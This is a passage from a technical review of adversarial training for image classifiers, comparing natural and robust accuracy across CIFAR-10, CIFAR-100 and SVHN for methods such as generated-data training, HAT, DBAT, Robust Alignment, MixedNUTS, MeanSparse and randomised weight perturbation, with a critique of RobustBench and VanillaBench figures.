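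A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, it produces a new picture. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such a model to enlarge the training set. They first trained the generator and an undefended classifier on the original training images alone. The classifier then labelled a large number of generated images, and a robust network trained on both sets by minimising

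α · (average adversarial loss on original images with their true labels) + (1 − α) · (average adversarial loss on generated images with the classifier's labels)

where α sets the weight of the original images. The undefended classifier sees the generated images before PGD perturbs them, so its weakness under attack matters little. It has to be accurate on realistic images, and the generator must rarely produce images that happen to fool it. The generator must also be able to produce realistic images, though it may produce others too. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives much the same three conditions.

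Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each CIFAR-10 class and sampled 100,000 images per class. Although these images were extremely blurry, training on batches with 20% of them and 80% original images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept most of this procedure but used a newer diffusion model that takes the desired class as an input. That class becomes the image's label, so no classifier has to guess it. For their smaller CIFAR sets, they generated five million images and kept the million that an undefended network scored highest within each class, while for larger sets they kept every image. They trained with TRADES.

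The table gives natural accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second, in per cent. The CIFAR networks are WideResNet-70-16s and the SVHN networks are WideResNet-28-10s.

| Dataset | Budget | No generated images | Older diffusion model | Newer diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 85.29 / 57.14 | 88.74 / 66.11 | 93.25 / 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 90.90 / 74.50 | 92.41 / 80.42 | 95.54 / 84.86 |
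| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 60.86 / 30.03 | 63.56 / 34.64 | 75.22 / 42.67 |
| SVHN | L-infinity | 92.87 / 56.83 | 94.15 / 60.90 | 95.56 / 64.01 |

In the column for the older model, the first and last rows are Gowal and colleagues' results, and the middle two come from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. For the middle two settings, Gowal and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 78.31% and 33.49%. The last column is from Wang, Pang and colleagues, who used 50 million generated images and report L2 results only for CIFAR-10. Training settings differ between the columns, so generated images may not explain all of each gain.

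Natural and robust accuracy both rise in every row. From the first column to the last, natural accuracy rises by 14.4 points on CIFAR-100, 8.0 on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 4.6 on CIFAR-10 under L2 and 2.7 on SVHN. The gain is largest on CIFAR-100, which has the fewest images per class, and smallest on SVHN, which has the most.

The gap in natural accuracy between the L2 and L-infinity networks also narrows with generated images. On CIFAR-10, the L2 network's natural accuracy is 5.6 points higher without generated images, 2.5 points higher with one million and 2.3 points higher with 50 million. Part of this narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since the L2 network had less room to improve.

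The L-infinity networks in the last column are still less accurate than Levi and Kontorovich's undefended networks, by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. The L2 network is about level on CIFAR-10, at 95.54% against 95.43%. The comparison favors the robust networks, because the undefended ones were trained only on the original images and were smaller on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An undefended WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same 50 million images would be a fairer baseline, but Wang, Pang and colleagues don't report one.

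### What the extra images do to overfitting

Wang, Pang and colleagues also tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, varying only the number of generated images. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, so a larger generated set meant that its images repeated less often, with no extra training.

| Generated images | Natural, last (%) | PGD-40, best (%) | PGD-40, last (%) |
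|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59 | 55.66 | 46.47 |
| 50,000 | 85.47 | 56.96 | 50.02 |
| 100,000 | 87.47 | 59.85 | 54.95 |
| 200,000 | 89.48 | 61.69 | 60.32 |
| 500,000 | 90.58 | 63.85 | 63.69 |
| 1 million | 90.89 | 64.67 | 64.50 |
| 50 million | 91.15 | 65.35 | 65.23 |

Without generated images, robust accuracy falls by 9.2 points between the best and last checkpoints, but with 500,000 it hardly falls. Increasing the number of generated images from zero to 500,000 also raises natural accuracy at the last checkpoint by 8.0 points. Accuracy on the training images falls as the training set grows, because the network can no longer memorise it.

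AWP also removed nearly all the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, but it lowered natural accuracy at the last checkpoint by 3.45 points. Removing robust overfitting therefore doesn't have to reduce natural accuracy, and the drop with AWP must come from how it works or how strongly the experimenters applied it. AWP restricts the weights the network can learn, whereas generated images add training examples without restricting the weights.

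The gains nearly stop beyond 500,000 generated images, which Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. With 20 million images and larger batches, however, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised natural accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered both accuracies, even with early stopping.

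It may seem odd that images from a generator help at all, when the generator has seen nothing but the original training set. Theory at least explains why robust training needs so many examples. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, restate three earlier theorems about a pair of Gaussian classes with d features. According to the first, a single labelled example can be enough to learn a classifier with 99% natural accuracy. According to the second, any learning method facing an L-infinity attacker with radius ε does little better than guessing if it has fewer examples than a constant times

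ε²√d / log d

In the third theorem, a classifier learned from one labelled example labels on the order of ε²√d unlabelled examples, and training on those gives 99% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' procedure has the same structure. But the theorem assumes that the unlabelled examples are fresh draws from the true distribution, and a generator only approximates that distribution. None of the three theorems predicts how extra examples change the natural accuracy of a robust network.

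The labels of generated images seem to matter as well as the images' quality. Wang, Pang and colleagues measured quality by FID, a distance between the generated and real images, where lower is better. Images from a generator without class control had an FID of 1.96 and led to 89.76% natural accuracy. Images from the class-controlled generator, run for only ten steps, had a worse FID of 2.48 but led to 90.96%. More reliable labels probably explain the gain, although the two sets could also differ in how evenly they cover the classes.

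None of these experiments added AWP. The closest evidence comes from RST, which trains on 500,000 extra photographs and lost natural accuracy in both published tests with AWP. Perhaps the extra photographs had already reduced the overfitting, so AWP had little left to improve and mainly lowered natural accuracy. Running AWP for each row of the table above would test this. If the explanation is right, AWP's effect on natural accuracy should get worse as the number of images grows.

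### Larger networks and the 90% limit

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and larger networks could go on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, at seven levels of image quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

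loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E are lower when the generated images are better.

According to the formula, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network was too large for the amount of computation they used. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. Their largest run used a WideResNet-94-16 and 500 million training samples.

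| Network | Natural (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang, Pang and colleagues' model | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-82-8, same computation | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| WideResNet-94-16, more computation | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rises by three points from the first row to the last, but natural accuracy rises by only 0.43 points. Both are far higher than with plain adversarial training, though natural accuracy remains below that of an undefended network. How the gains are split between natural and robust accuracy depends partly on the loss. All three networks used TRADES with β at 5. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that lowering β to 2 on a smaller network raised natural accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 1.0 point.

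The formula, extrapolated to perfect generated images and unlimited computation, predicts a robust accuracy of about 90%. Matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The formula does not predict natural accuracy separately, because the loss it describes mixes unmodified and attacked images.

To check the 90% limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and got about 64% right on average. If people would also correctly label every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula.

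The team classed 727 of the attacked images, or 7% of the test set, as invalid because people could no longer reliably see the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network predicted the same wrong class that most labellers chose. In the others, no object was clear. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimate for humans was 96.46%.

The labellers also made mistakes without the attack. Their accuracy on the unmodified versions of the images was about 25 points higher, so they got roughly 11% of those wrong. Such mistakes account for about three of the 9.5 points by which people fall short of 100%, and the attack accounts for the rest. The estimate also rests on three people who were all involved in the research, and the agreement with the formula may be partly luck.

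Still, the study weakens the common assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees. It also suggests why L-infinity training might lower natural accuracy on photographs. If some training attacks turn a picture of a horse into a convincing deer, the network has to learn to call a deer a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training attacks do create invalid images. They didn't examine SVHN or the L2 budget. A similar count there would show whether invalid images are rarer in the settings where AWP raised natural accuracy.

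### Training objectives that relax the boundary

Some methods try to raise natural accuracy without extra data by changing what the network has to learn. Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), which Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced, starts from the idea that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images than the budget requires. An unmodified image of a neighbouring class may then end up on the wrong side. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins in the directions of attack, and attributes the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy partly to them.

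HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) sets out, PGD first finds an attacked image x′, and the method then goes twice as far in the same direction to get a helper image:

x_helper = x + 2(x′ − x)

A network trained only on unmodified images supplies the helper's label. If x is a cat that the attack pushes towards "dog", this network may give the helper the label "dog". The robust network then has to classify x′ as "cat" and the helper as "dog", which keeps the boundary between one and two budgets from x.

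Levi and Kontorovich tested HAT under L-infinity alongside their own method, double boundary adversarial training (DBAT). DBAT adds a separate class for the attacked images of each original class, so a CIFAR-10 network learns 20 classes. At test time, each original class gets the higher of its two probabilities. This way, attacked cats and ordinary cats can occupy separate regions, and the boundaries around ordinary images can stay simple. Each cell gives natural accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

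| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | HAT | DBAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.10 / 51.52 | 84.86 / 48.85 | 95.01 / 40.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.73 / 24.12 | 58.73 / 23.34 | 75.18 / 18.17 |
| SVHN | 89.90 / 45.25 | 92.06 / 52.06 | 96.86 / 40.49 |

HAT improves natural accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100 and SVHN but not on CIFAR-10, and it raises both natural and robust accuracy only on SVHN. Its natural accuracy stays well below that of the undefended networks on all three datasets. In figures that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, HAT again has higher natural accuracy than plain adversarial training (59.19% against 56.56%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (23.75% against 25.02%).

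Hameed and Buesser (2022) observe in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that several remedies for robust overfitting, including weight perturbation based on images with low loss, reduce natural accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. Adding helper images to these methods raised natural accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Excessive margins may therefore also contribute to AWP's loss of natural accuracy, but testing this would require measuring the margins with and without AWP.

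DBAT nearly matches the undefended network's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and equals it on SVHN, but its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 11.4 points lower than that of plain adversarial training. This gap doesn't appear under PGD, where the two methods score 54.61% and 54.46%. Levi and Kontorovich think the extra classes are too specific to PGD's images. Giving those classes eight times the weight in training raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.91% but lowered natural accuracy to 92.56%.

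Changing the loss improved both natural and robust accuracy in one study. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) combines a classification loss on the unmodified image with a penalty on how much an attack can change the gaps between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. Compared with TRADES under L-infinity, using the same networks and settings, it raised natural accuracy from 85.34% to 86.16% on CIFAR-10, from 60.56% to 63.10% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.03% to 93.98% on SVHN. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.7, 1.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. The comparison does not include an undefended network, but natural accuracy on all three datasets is still lower than that of undefended networks.

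### Robust Alignment

In April 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues published a method that treats images differently according to how close they are to the decision boundary. They call a correctly classified image a boundary image if an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change its predicted label. When they weakened the training attack only on boundary images, natural accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

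Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT) therefore uses a tenth of the perturbation budget for boundary images and the full budget for the rest. It also adds a consistency term. Ordinary augmentation turns each training image into two different copies, and PGD attacks both. The term trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. The aim is for the network's internal response to change gradually as a perturbation grows, instead of staying flat and then jumping.

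A second version, RAAT++, uses a stricter loss based on MART. Arrows go from the result with plain adversarial training to the result with RAAT, and all results are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Natural (%) | AutoAttack (%) | RAAT++, natural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 | 79.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 | 82.80 |
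| CIFAR-10 | L2 | ResNet-18 | 87.76 → 89.17 | 66.36 → 67.95 | 86.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | ResNet-18 | 56.56 → 58.53 | 25.02 → 25.65 | 53.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95 → 59.89 | 27.27 → 27.81 | 58.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | ResNet-18 | 65.00 → 66.12 | 39.27 → 40.25 | 62.43 |

On the small network, RAAT raises both accuracies under both norms, so a method without extra data can avoid the loss of accuracy that AWP shows under L-infinity on photographs. The gain in natural accuracy disappears on the larger network. An older consistency method, which only trains the network to make matching predictions on the two attacked copies, reached the same 58.53% on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, so the consistency term may account for much of the gain there.

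RAAT++ has lower natural accuracy than plain adversarial training in all six rows. Wang, Ye and colleagues count it as an improvement because it beats MART, the method it extends, in every row. Neither version comes near the natural accuracy of an undefended network, such as Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, which had 95.09% on CIFAR-10 and 75.42% on CIFAR-100.

### Blending a robust and an undefended model

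Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave the training of robust networks alone and combine a finished one with an undefended one. The mixture gives each class the probability

(1 − α) · (undefended model's probability) + α · (robust model's probability)

with α between 0.5 and 1. It relies on a difference in confidence. Robust models tend to be much surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, even under attack, whereas undefended models are often extremely sure of the wrong answers that attacks produce.

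To stop that false confidence from doing extra harm, Bai and colleagues make the undefended model always assign a probability of 1 to its chosen class. When the two models disagree, the combined classifier follows the robust model only if the robust model's probability for its own choice exceeds its probability for the undefended model's choice by more than (1 − α)/α, which is one third when α is 0.75.

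Suppose the undefended model correctly labels an unmodified picture of a horse, while the robust model gives "deer" 0.45 and "horse" 0.35. The robust model's lead for "deer" is only 0.10, so the mixture outputs "horse". Now suppose an attack on a picture of a deer makes the undefended model predict "ship", while the robust model gives "deer" 0.60 and "ship" 0.05. The lead is now 0.55, so the mixture outputs "deer". MixedNUTS, which requires no retraining of either model, also passes the robust model's scores through a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to widen the difference between confident and uncertain predictions.

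On CIFAR-100 under L-infinity, the mixture had 83.08% natural accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, which were 7.86 points higher and 0.87 points lower than those of the best single robust model at the time. That model's figures match those of Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 95.19% natural and 69.71% robust accuracy. Fixing the undefended model's probabilities at 0 and 1 removes the gradients that ordinary attacks use, so Bai and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack with attacks designed for the mixture.

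The mixture has far higher natural accuracy than plain adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100 it also exceeds the 79.30% of Levi and Kontorovich's undefended network. But the proper comparison is with the undefended model inside the mixture. Bai and colleagues' method assumes that whenever the robust model classifies an unmodified image correctly, the undefended model does too. If so, the robust model can't correct any of the undefended model's errors on unmodified images, and the mixture's natural accuracy can at best equal the undefended model's.

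Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network could also be either accurate or robust, but its user had to know which images an attacker had altered. MixedNUTS uses the robust model's confidence instead. The robust model itself is no more accurate than before, so the mixture's success is not evidence that adversarial training under L-infinity could preserve more natural accuracy.

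## What the benchmarks show across datasets and norms

Papers on adversarial training use different networks, training settings and attacks, so accuracies reported for the same nominal baseline can differ by several points. A benchmark removes some of this variation by testing every model the same way. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, covers only three of the six combinations of dataset and norm in the AWP case study. It has no SVHN results, so comparisons between SVHN and the CIFAR datasets depend on individual papers.

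### Three of the six settings have a leaderboard

| Dataset | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 models | 20 models |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 models | No leaderboard |
| SVHN | No leaderboard | No leaderboard |

These counts of defended models come from Bunzel, who made them for VanillaBench in July 2026. Other leaderboards cover the larger photographs in ImageNet and images damaged by fog, blur and similar effects. In spring 2026 the newest models on the three CIFAR lists dated from 2024, so later methods, such as Robust Alignment, were missing.

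RobustBench admits only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation loop for each image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench tests every admitted model with AutoAttack, and researchers can submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any of these attacks.

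A model can be on the list without being robust. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity have less than 2% robust accuracy, although their natural accuracy is between 89% and 94%. Another model has a natural accuracy of only 44.73% because it was trained for robustness that can be proved mathematically. Averages over the whole list include these five models.

AWP appears four times on the CIFAR lists. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, its TRADES version ranks 56th and its RST version 33rd. A WideResNet-34-10 with AWP ranks 15th of 20 under L2, with 88.51% natural and 73.66% robust accuracy, and another ranks 30th of 38 on CIFAR-100. Neither of these last two is listed alongside an otherwise identical model without AWP, so one can't tell from the leaderboard whether AWP raised or lowered their natural accuracy.

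### The leading entries

For each list, the first row below is the entry with the highest robust accuracy and the second is the one with the highest natural accuracy.

| Leaderboard | Entry | Natural (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | Adaptive smoothing, combined networks | 95.23 | 68.06 |
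| CIFAR-10, L2 | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | *Fixing Data Augmentation*, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.74 | 82.32 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | Adaptive smoothing, combined networks | 85.21 | 38.72 |

Adaptive smoothing, like MixedNUTS, blends a robust network with a second, more accurate one. Under L-infinity, such combinations have the highest natural accuracy on both datasets. Under L2, a single robust network trained with extra data has the highest natural accuracy, 0.2 points above that of the network with the highest robust accuracy.

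VanillaBench ranks different models first because it uses only AutoAttack results. Its most robust model in every track uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse adds an operator before the activation functions to replace feature values close to their mean with the mean. This tends to suppress the effect of small changes to an image while preserving larger differences between images.

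The next table compares four networks before and after this modification. The last column gives the result after stronger attacks.

| Setting and network | Original, robust (%) | MeanSparse, natural (%) | MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | MeanSparse, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
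| CIFAR-10, L2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The L2 row assumes that the original is Wang, Pang and colleagues' network, which has almost the same natural accuracy.

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse seems to add 1.0 to 2.3 points of robust accuracy. But the operator is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero and gradient attacks get no useful direction, much as happens to PGD with an overconfident network. All four modified networks also have lower reported figures, which make them 0.4 to 2.1 points less robust than the originals. For the three L-infinity networks, RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard attribute these figures to an attack that uses BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs each image through the real operator but computes the gradient as if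 the operator were smooth. The L2 entry with 95.51% natural accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 84.33%, not 87.28%.

### How VanillaBench measures the loss of natural accuracy

RobustBench lists only one undefended network for CIFAR-10, so a reader can't tell how much natural accuracy each defence gave up. Bunzel calculates this for every defended model as

gap = natural accuracy of the robust model − natural accuracy of an undefended reference

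A negative gap means a loss of accuracy. The gap depends heavily on the reference classifier, and VanillaBench uses several. The most demanding is the best undefended classifier listed on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Others are the median classifier there, the median of the top ten, and the best one from the year the robust model appeared. The most useful reference for measuring the effect of adversarial training is an undefended network of the same architecture. Bunzel took these accuracies from published papers and public code collections.

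| Setting | Mean natural accuracy (%) | Gap to best classifier | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |

Comparing each robust model with an undefended model of the same architecture reduces the measured accuracy loss by more than a third in each row. The best undefended classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100, but they use different architectures, so comparing a robust WideResNet with them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Using the best undefended classifier from the same year changes the average loss by at most 0.1 points, because undefended networks had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019.

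Only 60 of the 154 architecture matches on the CIFAR datasets are exact.

Even an exact architecture match is imprecise, because undefended networks with the same architecture can differ in accuracy. VanillaBench uses 96.0% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench's undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78%. For a ResNet-18, VanillaBench uses 93.02%, while Hou and Liu's undefended network reached 95.09%. Training details probably account for much of this variation, so the average gaps could be off by a point or more in either direction.

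The choice of related architecture as the undefended baseline can determine whether a robust network appears to lose or gain natural accuracy. No published figure exists for an undefended WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel substitutes a WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. Three of the L2 networks on CIFAR-10 exceed that figure, by 0.17, 0.20 and 0.40 points. But 95.34% is a low estimate for a network as large as WideResNet-70-16, since VanillaBench lists the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0%. All three networks would fall slightly short of that.

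### A mistaken reference for CIFAR-100

The average gap of 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 is too large. Bunzel puts the MeanSparse network, which has 75.13% natural accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. That is the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, while undefended WideResNets reach only about 80% on CIFAR-100. The largest gap in the track, 34.48 points, also matches this reference exactly, for a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% natural accuracy.

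Of the 38 CIFAR-100 models, six are single WideResNet-70-16 networks and three are combined models that contain one. Comparing the six single networks instead with 80.75%, the figure VanillaBench uses for a WideResNet-28-10 on this dataset, would reduce the average gap to 15.2 points. If the three combined models had the same wrong reference, correcting them too would reduce it to 14.0. The average for exact matches, which the mistake doesn't affect, is 13.96 points, so about 14 points is the better estimate of the loss on CIFAR-100.

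The captions of the paper's charts also contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest natural accuracy of any robust model on CIFAR-10, but the table's average is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79 to 95% on CIFAR-100, where the table's average is 66.61%. The tables are more reliable here because their averages for CIFAR-100 and for CIFAR-10 under L2 match the individual entries on RobustBench.

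### The same training method under both norms

VanillaBench's average loss on CIFAR-10 is 4.1 points smaller under L2 than under L-infinity, but the two tracks contain different models, which can badly distort a comparison. Among the ten most robust models in each track, average natural accuracy is 93.80% under L2 and 93.65% under L-infinity, so the norm appears to make little difference. However, ten models make up half of the L2 track and only a tenth of the L-infinity track, where recent networks trained on huge numbers of generated images fill the top places.

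A fairer comparison pairs a network on one of RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 leaderboards with a network on the other that comes from the same paper and has the same architecture and type of extra data. The table shows eight of the 14 such pairs, including two from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which trained the same large network with and without extra data.

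| Paper | Network | Extra images | Natural, L-infinity (%) | Natural, L2 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 90.90 | +5.61 |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional data | 91.10 | 94.74 | +3.64 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-28-10 | Generated | 87.33 | 91.79 | +4.46 |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 88.54 | 92.41 | +3.87 |
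| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | WideResNet-70-16 | Additional data | 92.23 | 95.74 | +3.51 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 93.25 | 95.54 | +2.29 |
| AWP | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 85.36 | 88.51 | +3.15 |
| *MMA Training* | WideResNet-28-4 | None | 84.36 | 88.02 | +3.66 |

The L2 network has higher natural accuracy in all 14 pairs, by 2.3 to 6.8 points, with an average of 4.0. Judging by their names, the two models in the pair with the largest difference also seem to have used different image augmentation. The average difference is almost the same as VanillaBench's, so the mix of models in the two tracks doesn't seem to have caused the difference between the norms. The difference within a pair also doesn't depend on any undefended reference, since both networks would have the same one.

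These pairs confirm that robust networks keep more natural accuracy under the milder L2 budget, but they can't show whether a particular defence helps more under one norm than the other.

Additional data can also affect the VanillaBench gaps. In *Uncovering the Limits*, adding data without changing the architecture raised natural accuracy by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 under L2, and 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 under L-infinity. Most of the undefended references with matching architectures lack such data, so when a robust network has it, the gap understates how much adversarial training reduced natural accuracy.

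According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 models under L-infinity and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models used additional data. These shares probably understate the use of additional data, because RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data. The top ten models on its CIFAR-10 list under L-infinity all depend on generated images, either because they trained on them directly or because they build on a network that did.

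### Randomised adversarial training in all six settings

For SVHN, and for CIFAR-100 under L2, the evidence must come from papers that run their own comparisons. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tests one method on all three datasets under both norms. Like AWP, the method shifts the network's weights during training, but the shifts are random rather than chosen to increase the loss the most.

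The method starts from TRADES, which penalises a network when an attack changes its output. With θ for the weights and u for a small amount of Gaussian noise, the loss becomes

CE( f(x; θ), y ) + β · average over u of D( f(x; θ + u), f(x′; θ + u) )

Here x is the unmodified image, x′ is the attacked one and D measures how much the two outputs differ. Averaging over many samples of noise would take too long, so Jin and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there:

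f(x; θ + u) ≈ f(x; θ) + f′(x; θ) · u + ½ · u · f″(x; θ) · u

The derivatives are with respect to the weights. If D compares only the first term for the two images, the method is essentially TRADES. The second term adds a penalty when the slopes of the two images' outputs differ, and the third adds one when their curvatures differ.

Suppose a network has a single weight and gives the correct class a score of 0.70 for both the unmodified and the attacked image. TRADES would then have no difference to correct. But if the slope of the score with respect to the weight is 2 for the unmodified image and 5 for the attacked one, raising the weight by 0.01 changes the scores to 0.72 and 0.75. The slope penalty pushes the network towards weights where the two scores stay close after such a change.

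Jin and colleagues combined this with AWP, so their baseline in the six-setting test is AWP with TRADES rather than plain adversarial training. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 three times per setting with β = 6, and measured natural accuracy at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| Dataset | Budget | AWP with TRADES, natural (%) | Randomised training added, natural (%) | Change |
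|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L-infinity | 93.77 | 95.11 | +1.34 |
| SVHN | L2 | 92.86 | 93.98 | +1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 82.78 | 84.27 | +1.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 87.05 | 88.41 | +1.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 58.33 | 61.08 | +2.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 62.87 | 65.59 | +2.72 |

Natural accuracy rises in every setting, and the gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are at least as large as those on SVHN. On each dataset, the gains under the two norms are within about 0.2 points of each other. The standard deviations were below 0.40 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

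Robust accuracy also rises, though the L-infinity evidence for this small network is weaker. Under L2, accuracy against AutoAttack improves by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Under L-infinity, the six-setting test uses only attacks crafted on a different network, which are easier to withstand. Jin and colleagues did run AutoAttack under L-infinity on a WideResNet-34-10, where robust accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.6% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100. However, adding randomised training to TRADES on this network increased training time by 42% and doubled the memory needed.

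The L2 results also suggest that PGD-20 may overstate robust accuracy on SVHN. For AWP with TRADES, robust accuracy fell from 72.08% under PGD-20 to 71.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but from 72.45% to 63.8% on SVHN. The AWP case study measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 alone, so its SVHN figures under L2 may be several points too high. The attack affects its natural accuracies only through the choice of checkpoint.

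Two further comparisons in the paper bear on whether AWP lowers natural accuracy because networks lack capacity. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, adding AWP to TRADES lowered natural accuracy from 79.78% to 78.46% on VGG16, an older convolutional network, but raised it from 79.73% to 79.86% on MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones that has far fewer weights. If capacity decided the outcome, MobileNetV2 should have lost more accuracy than VGG16. The architectures differ in other ways, but the result weakens the case, based on three pairs of networks, that AWP reduces natural accuracy less in larger networks.

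### How often the AWP pattern recurs

The first row of the next table gives the sign of AWP's effect on natural accuracy in each setting of the case study. The other rows cover methods tested under both norms on at least two datasets. Each cell lists the sign for the L-infinity attack first, then the sign for the L2 attack, both at the standard budgets. All results are for an 18-layer ResNet.

| Method | Compared with | Network | Robustness test | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
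|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | Plain | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | + / + | − / + | − / + |
| S2O | Plain | PreAct ResNet-18 | PGD-20 | + / + | + / + | + / + |
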